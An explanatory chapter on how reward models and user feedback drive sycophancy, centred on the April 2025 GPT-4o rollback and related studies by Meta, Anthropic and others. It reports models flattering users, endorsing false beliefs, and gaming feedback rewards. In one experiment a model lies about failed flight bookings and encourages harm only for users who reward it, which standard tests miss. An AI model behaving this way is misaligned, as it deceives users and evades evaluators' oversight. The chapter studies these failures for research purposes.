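A reward model that reasons in text can write out the differences it bases its judgment on. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train language models to do this in four steps. The model lists the differences between two responses, with quotations, and marks each as material or immaterial. It turns the material differences into written criteria, judges both responses by each criterion, and picks a winner.

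Training the model only on whether it picked the correct winner made its reasoning worse. The share of verdicts that were correct but lacked evidence matching a reference list of the important differences rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen an improvement. On RM-Bench, which penalizes judging by style, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8%.

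RightDiff therefore uses a reward that also depends on the evidence:

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct winner}]\times\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{matches}}s$$

Here $K$ is the number of points on the reference list and $s$, between 0 and 1, is how well a stated difference or criterion matches one of them. A model that picks the right winner and fully matches three of four points gets 0.75. A model that picks the right winner because of formatting gets 0, unless formatting is on the list. Each statement can match only one point, and extra statements don't count. Without the limit on extra statements, the model listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

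With this reward, correct verdicts without matching evidence fell to 5.1%, and accuracy rose to 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. The evidence figures measure agreement with a larger Qwen model, which wrote the reference lists. The researchers instructed that model to treat length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asked for them. This rule supplies information that the labels lack, but it is the researchers' choice and would be wrong for readers who find a well-formatted answer easier to use.

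Chen and colleagues report that RightDiff has the highest average score on the two benchmarks among the reward models they tested. But they left out some strong models. Duan and colleagues list an existing eight-billion-parameter model at 93.1% on RewardBench, above RightDiff's 86.1%.

The gains for the trained policy were also modest. Chen and colleagues used several reward models to label comparisons for DPO, then measured the resulting policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval. The policy trained with RightDiff's labels scored 42.5%, compared with 41.5% for one trained with an ordinary reward model's labels and 36.2% for the starting model. RightDiff also takes more compute to run than an ordinary reward model, because it generates an analysis before each verdict.

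## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT for about 500 million people a week. Four days later, it began rolling the update back. The new version had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it sought users' approval in ways that did them no good. OpenAI explained the problem in a brief post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a more detailed one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user reported on Reddit that it had praised a joke business idea, selling "shit on a stick", as genius and suggested investing $30,000.

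### What the update changed and what the tests showed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including measures of whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

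Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users. The users given the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

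The update had good test results, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

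The A/B test was a weak check on this update. According to OpenAI, these tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward trained the model to earn good thumbs ratings, so the model could do well on that measure even if its answers had not improved.

### What a thumbs-up records

Like a comparison, a thumbs-up gives at most one bit of information about a whole response, so it doesn't show whether the user liked the facts or the compliment. Most users never rate responses, so the few who do have a large influence. Suppose a flattering answer delights 20% of users and a candid one mildly satisfies 70%. If delighted users press thumbs-up 5% of the time and satisfied ones 1% of the time, the flattering answer gets 10 thumbs-ups per thousand users and the candid one gets 7.

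OpenAI hasn't said how often people press the buttons, but Meta has published figures for a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. At that rate, learning whether a reply got a heart provides about 0.011 bits of information on average. The researchers counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, so the negatives included good replies that nobody rated.

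Users also rate a single reply without seeing an alternative. In Meta's data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Comparing two replies to the same message would have shown whether users liked the goodbye itself.

Users also usually rate an answer before they know how the advice turns out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this with thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude, in a sample of over 500,000 interactions. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. The flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. But the share was well below average when the conversation showed that the user had already acted on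 such advice, often with regret, for example by sending a message Claude had written. When users had adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average, probably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. An experiment published in *Science* in March 2026, which Lee (2026) describes in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, had a control group and 2,405 participants in all. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologize than the control group. On one exploratory measure, 50% of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the control group. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

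With more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI could estimate users' approval more precisely, but not whether the answers helped them. To measure that, it would need a different kind of label, such as users' reports a week later on whether they were glad they had followed the advice.

### How much OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI is more tentative about the cause than about what it released and what its tests missed. Its "early assessment" is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first post, OpenAI had simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

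The most direct test would be to train the same model without the thumbs reward and compare the two, but neither post reports such a test. OpenAI also hasn't published how much weight it gave each reward signal, so outsiders can't calculate how much the thumbs reward contributed.

A small example shows how changes that look harmless could add up. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a candid one, and the thumbs reward scores it 1 point above. The starting policy gives each answer half the time, $\beta = 0.1$, and the two weights add up to one:

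| Weight on thumbs reward | Combined score gap for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.30 | 5% |
| 10% | −0.17 | 15% |
| 20% | −0.04 | 40% |
| 30% | +0.09 | 71% |

The first 10 points of weight add 10 percentage points of flattery, and the last 10 add 31. A developer who tested a weight of 10% and found the result acceptable could greatly underestimate how much flattery would result from a second change that weakened the primary reward further.

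### Earlier evidence that people prefer agreement

Two years before the update, Anthropic researchers had found signs that annotators prefer responses that match the user's beliefs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then predicted the annotators' choices from these features. The effect of any single feature on a response's chance of being chosen was at most about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

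Training can magnify a six-point preference for agreement. If annotators prefer the agreeing response 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is 0.24. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that starts out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 92% of the time, unless the disagreeing answers were better in some other way.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a short, plain correction. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

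The sycophantic answers in this test were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Ordinary optimization had mixed results. Picking the best of up to 32 responses with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so human comparisons can't be the only cause.

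### Experiments with user feedback as a reward

Han and colleagues' experiment is the closest published parallel to the GPT-4o update. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same but varying the weight on the predicted chance of a heart reaction. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

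| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The trained versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. It did best of the three on hearts, so anyone choosing which version to launch by that measure alone would have picked it. The researchers considered the version with a weight of 0.1 a better balance.

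In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model endorsed false or harmful ideas, which that experiment didn't measure. They repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs, and claimed to have booked flights when the booking had failed.

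The model learned the harmful behavior even when few users rewarded it. In one setting, only 2% of the simulated users approved of harmful encouragement, and the model learned to identify them from their backgrounds and gave everyone else sensible advice. If it encouraged harm in every conversation with that 2%, a tester who read 100 random conversations would find about two harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the trained model and the original.

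Common safeguards worked poorly. Harmful behavior remained even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

The experiment used simulated users designed to reward bad behavior, so it shows what training can do with such ratings but not how common they are. GPT-4o's problem was also much less hidden, since people noticed it within a weekend.

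### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a policy agree more with false beliefs. Take a prompt in which the user states one, and let $p$ be the chance that the starting policy agrees. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting ones. In this notation, their result for the trained policy is

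$$P_{\text{trained}}(\text{agree})-p=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because of the exponential, a few responses with very high scores can determine which is larger. Suppose the policy initially agrees 20% of the time and all corrections score 0.2, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and 1% score 1, perhaps because they are especially charming. Training with $\beta = 1$ lowers the rate of agreement to 17%, but training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 88%, even though the reward model scores corrections higher on average. This is a form of overoptimization that a developer who checked only the average scores would not expect.

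Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's correct one. They generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections for each prompt and scored them with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

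The measurement has some weaknesses. The agreeing responses came from a model instructed to support the user, so the reward models may have rewarded their encouraging tone more than the agreement. At least one question, about the model's favorite color, has no false belief to correct. But the reward models gave similar results despite their different sizes, so a somewhat larger one probably wouldn't solve the problem.

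Shapira and colleagues also suspect that labelers favor sycophantic answers more when they wrote the prompt themselves, since people who hold a misconception will prefer the answer that confirms it. They didn't test this, but it would apply to every thumbs rating, because users rate answers to their own prompts.

They propose subtracting a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of agreeing responses whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. This keeps agreement at the starting policy's level and changes the trained policy as little as possible. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.34 points. To apply the penalty, the developer has to know which user beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

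### Whether the fault lay in the weights and the tests

Another explanation is that preference data are mostly fine, but OpenAI gave one signal too much influence and failed to test for the resulting sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the incident, blames lapses in quality control. OpenAI's account supports part of this view, since its primary reward had kept sycophancy in check before the update.

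The best evidence that people favor responses that agree with the user comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with users in three datasets of human choices. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

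This weakens the idea that annotators simply like flattery, but it doesn't rule out the data as a source of flattery. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, though −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train any models on these datasets, so they couldn't measure how much training would magnify a small preference.

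The contrast between the datasets is also evidence against a stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy. More labels of the same kind may never eliminate it, but different annotators, prompts and instructions can produce labels that favor correcting the user.

Results from Anthropic's newer reward model also fit the milder view. Sharma, McCain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the harmful patterns they had studied. Selecting responses with a standard reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, did not much change the share of bad responses. Users' thumbs ratings had leaned toward such conversations, so this roughly neutral reward model would offset a thumbs reward only weakly.

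The two explanations are compatible. Thumbs ratings probably pushed GPT-4o toward flattery, their weight was high enough to override the other reward signals, and the tests didn't measure flattery. A lower weight or a test for sycophancy might have prevented the release, but neither would have made thumbs ratings a better measure of what helps users.

### What OpenAI changed, and sycophancy since then

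OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. It said it would revise its use of feedback in training to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This addresses the timing problem directly, but users can be satisfied without benefiting, and long-term ratings will be even sparser than immediate ones.

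Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half of these weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, was one of three that had grown. In the *Science* study, people endorsed users' actions 39% of the time, and 11 models did so 49 percentage points more often.

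Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so a very low rate is achievable, at least on this test.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message made every model agree inappropriately more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model whose update OpenAI withdrew. The profiles were synthetic and closely matched the messages, so the effect may be smaller when a chatbot has only scattered memories of a user. Without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it.
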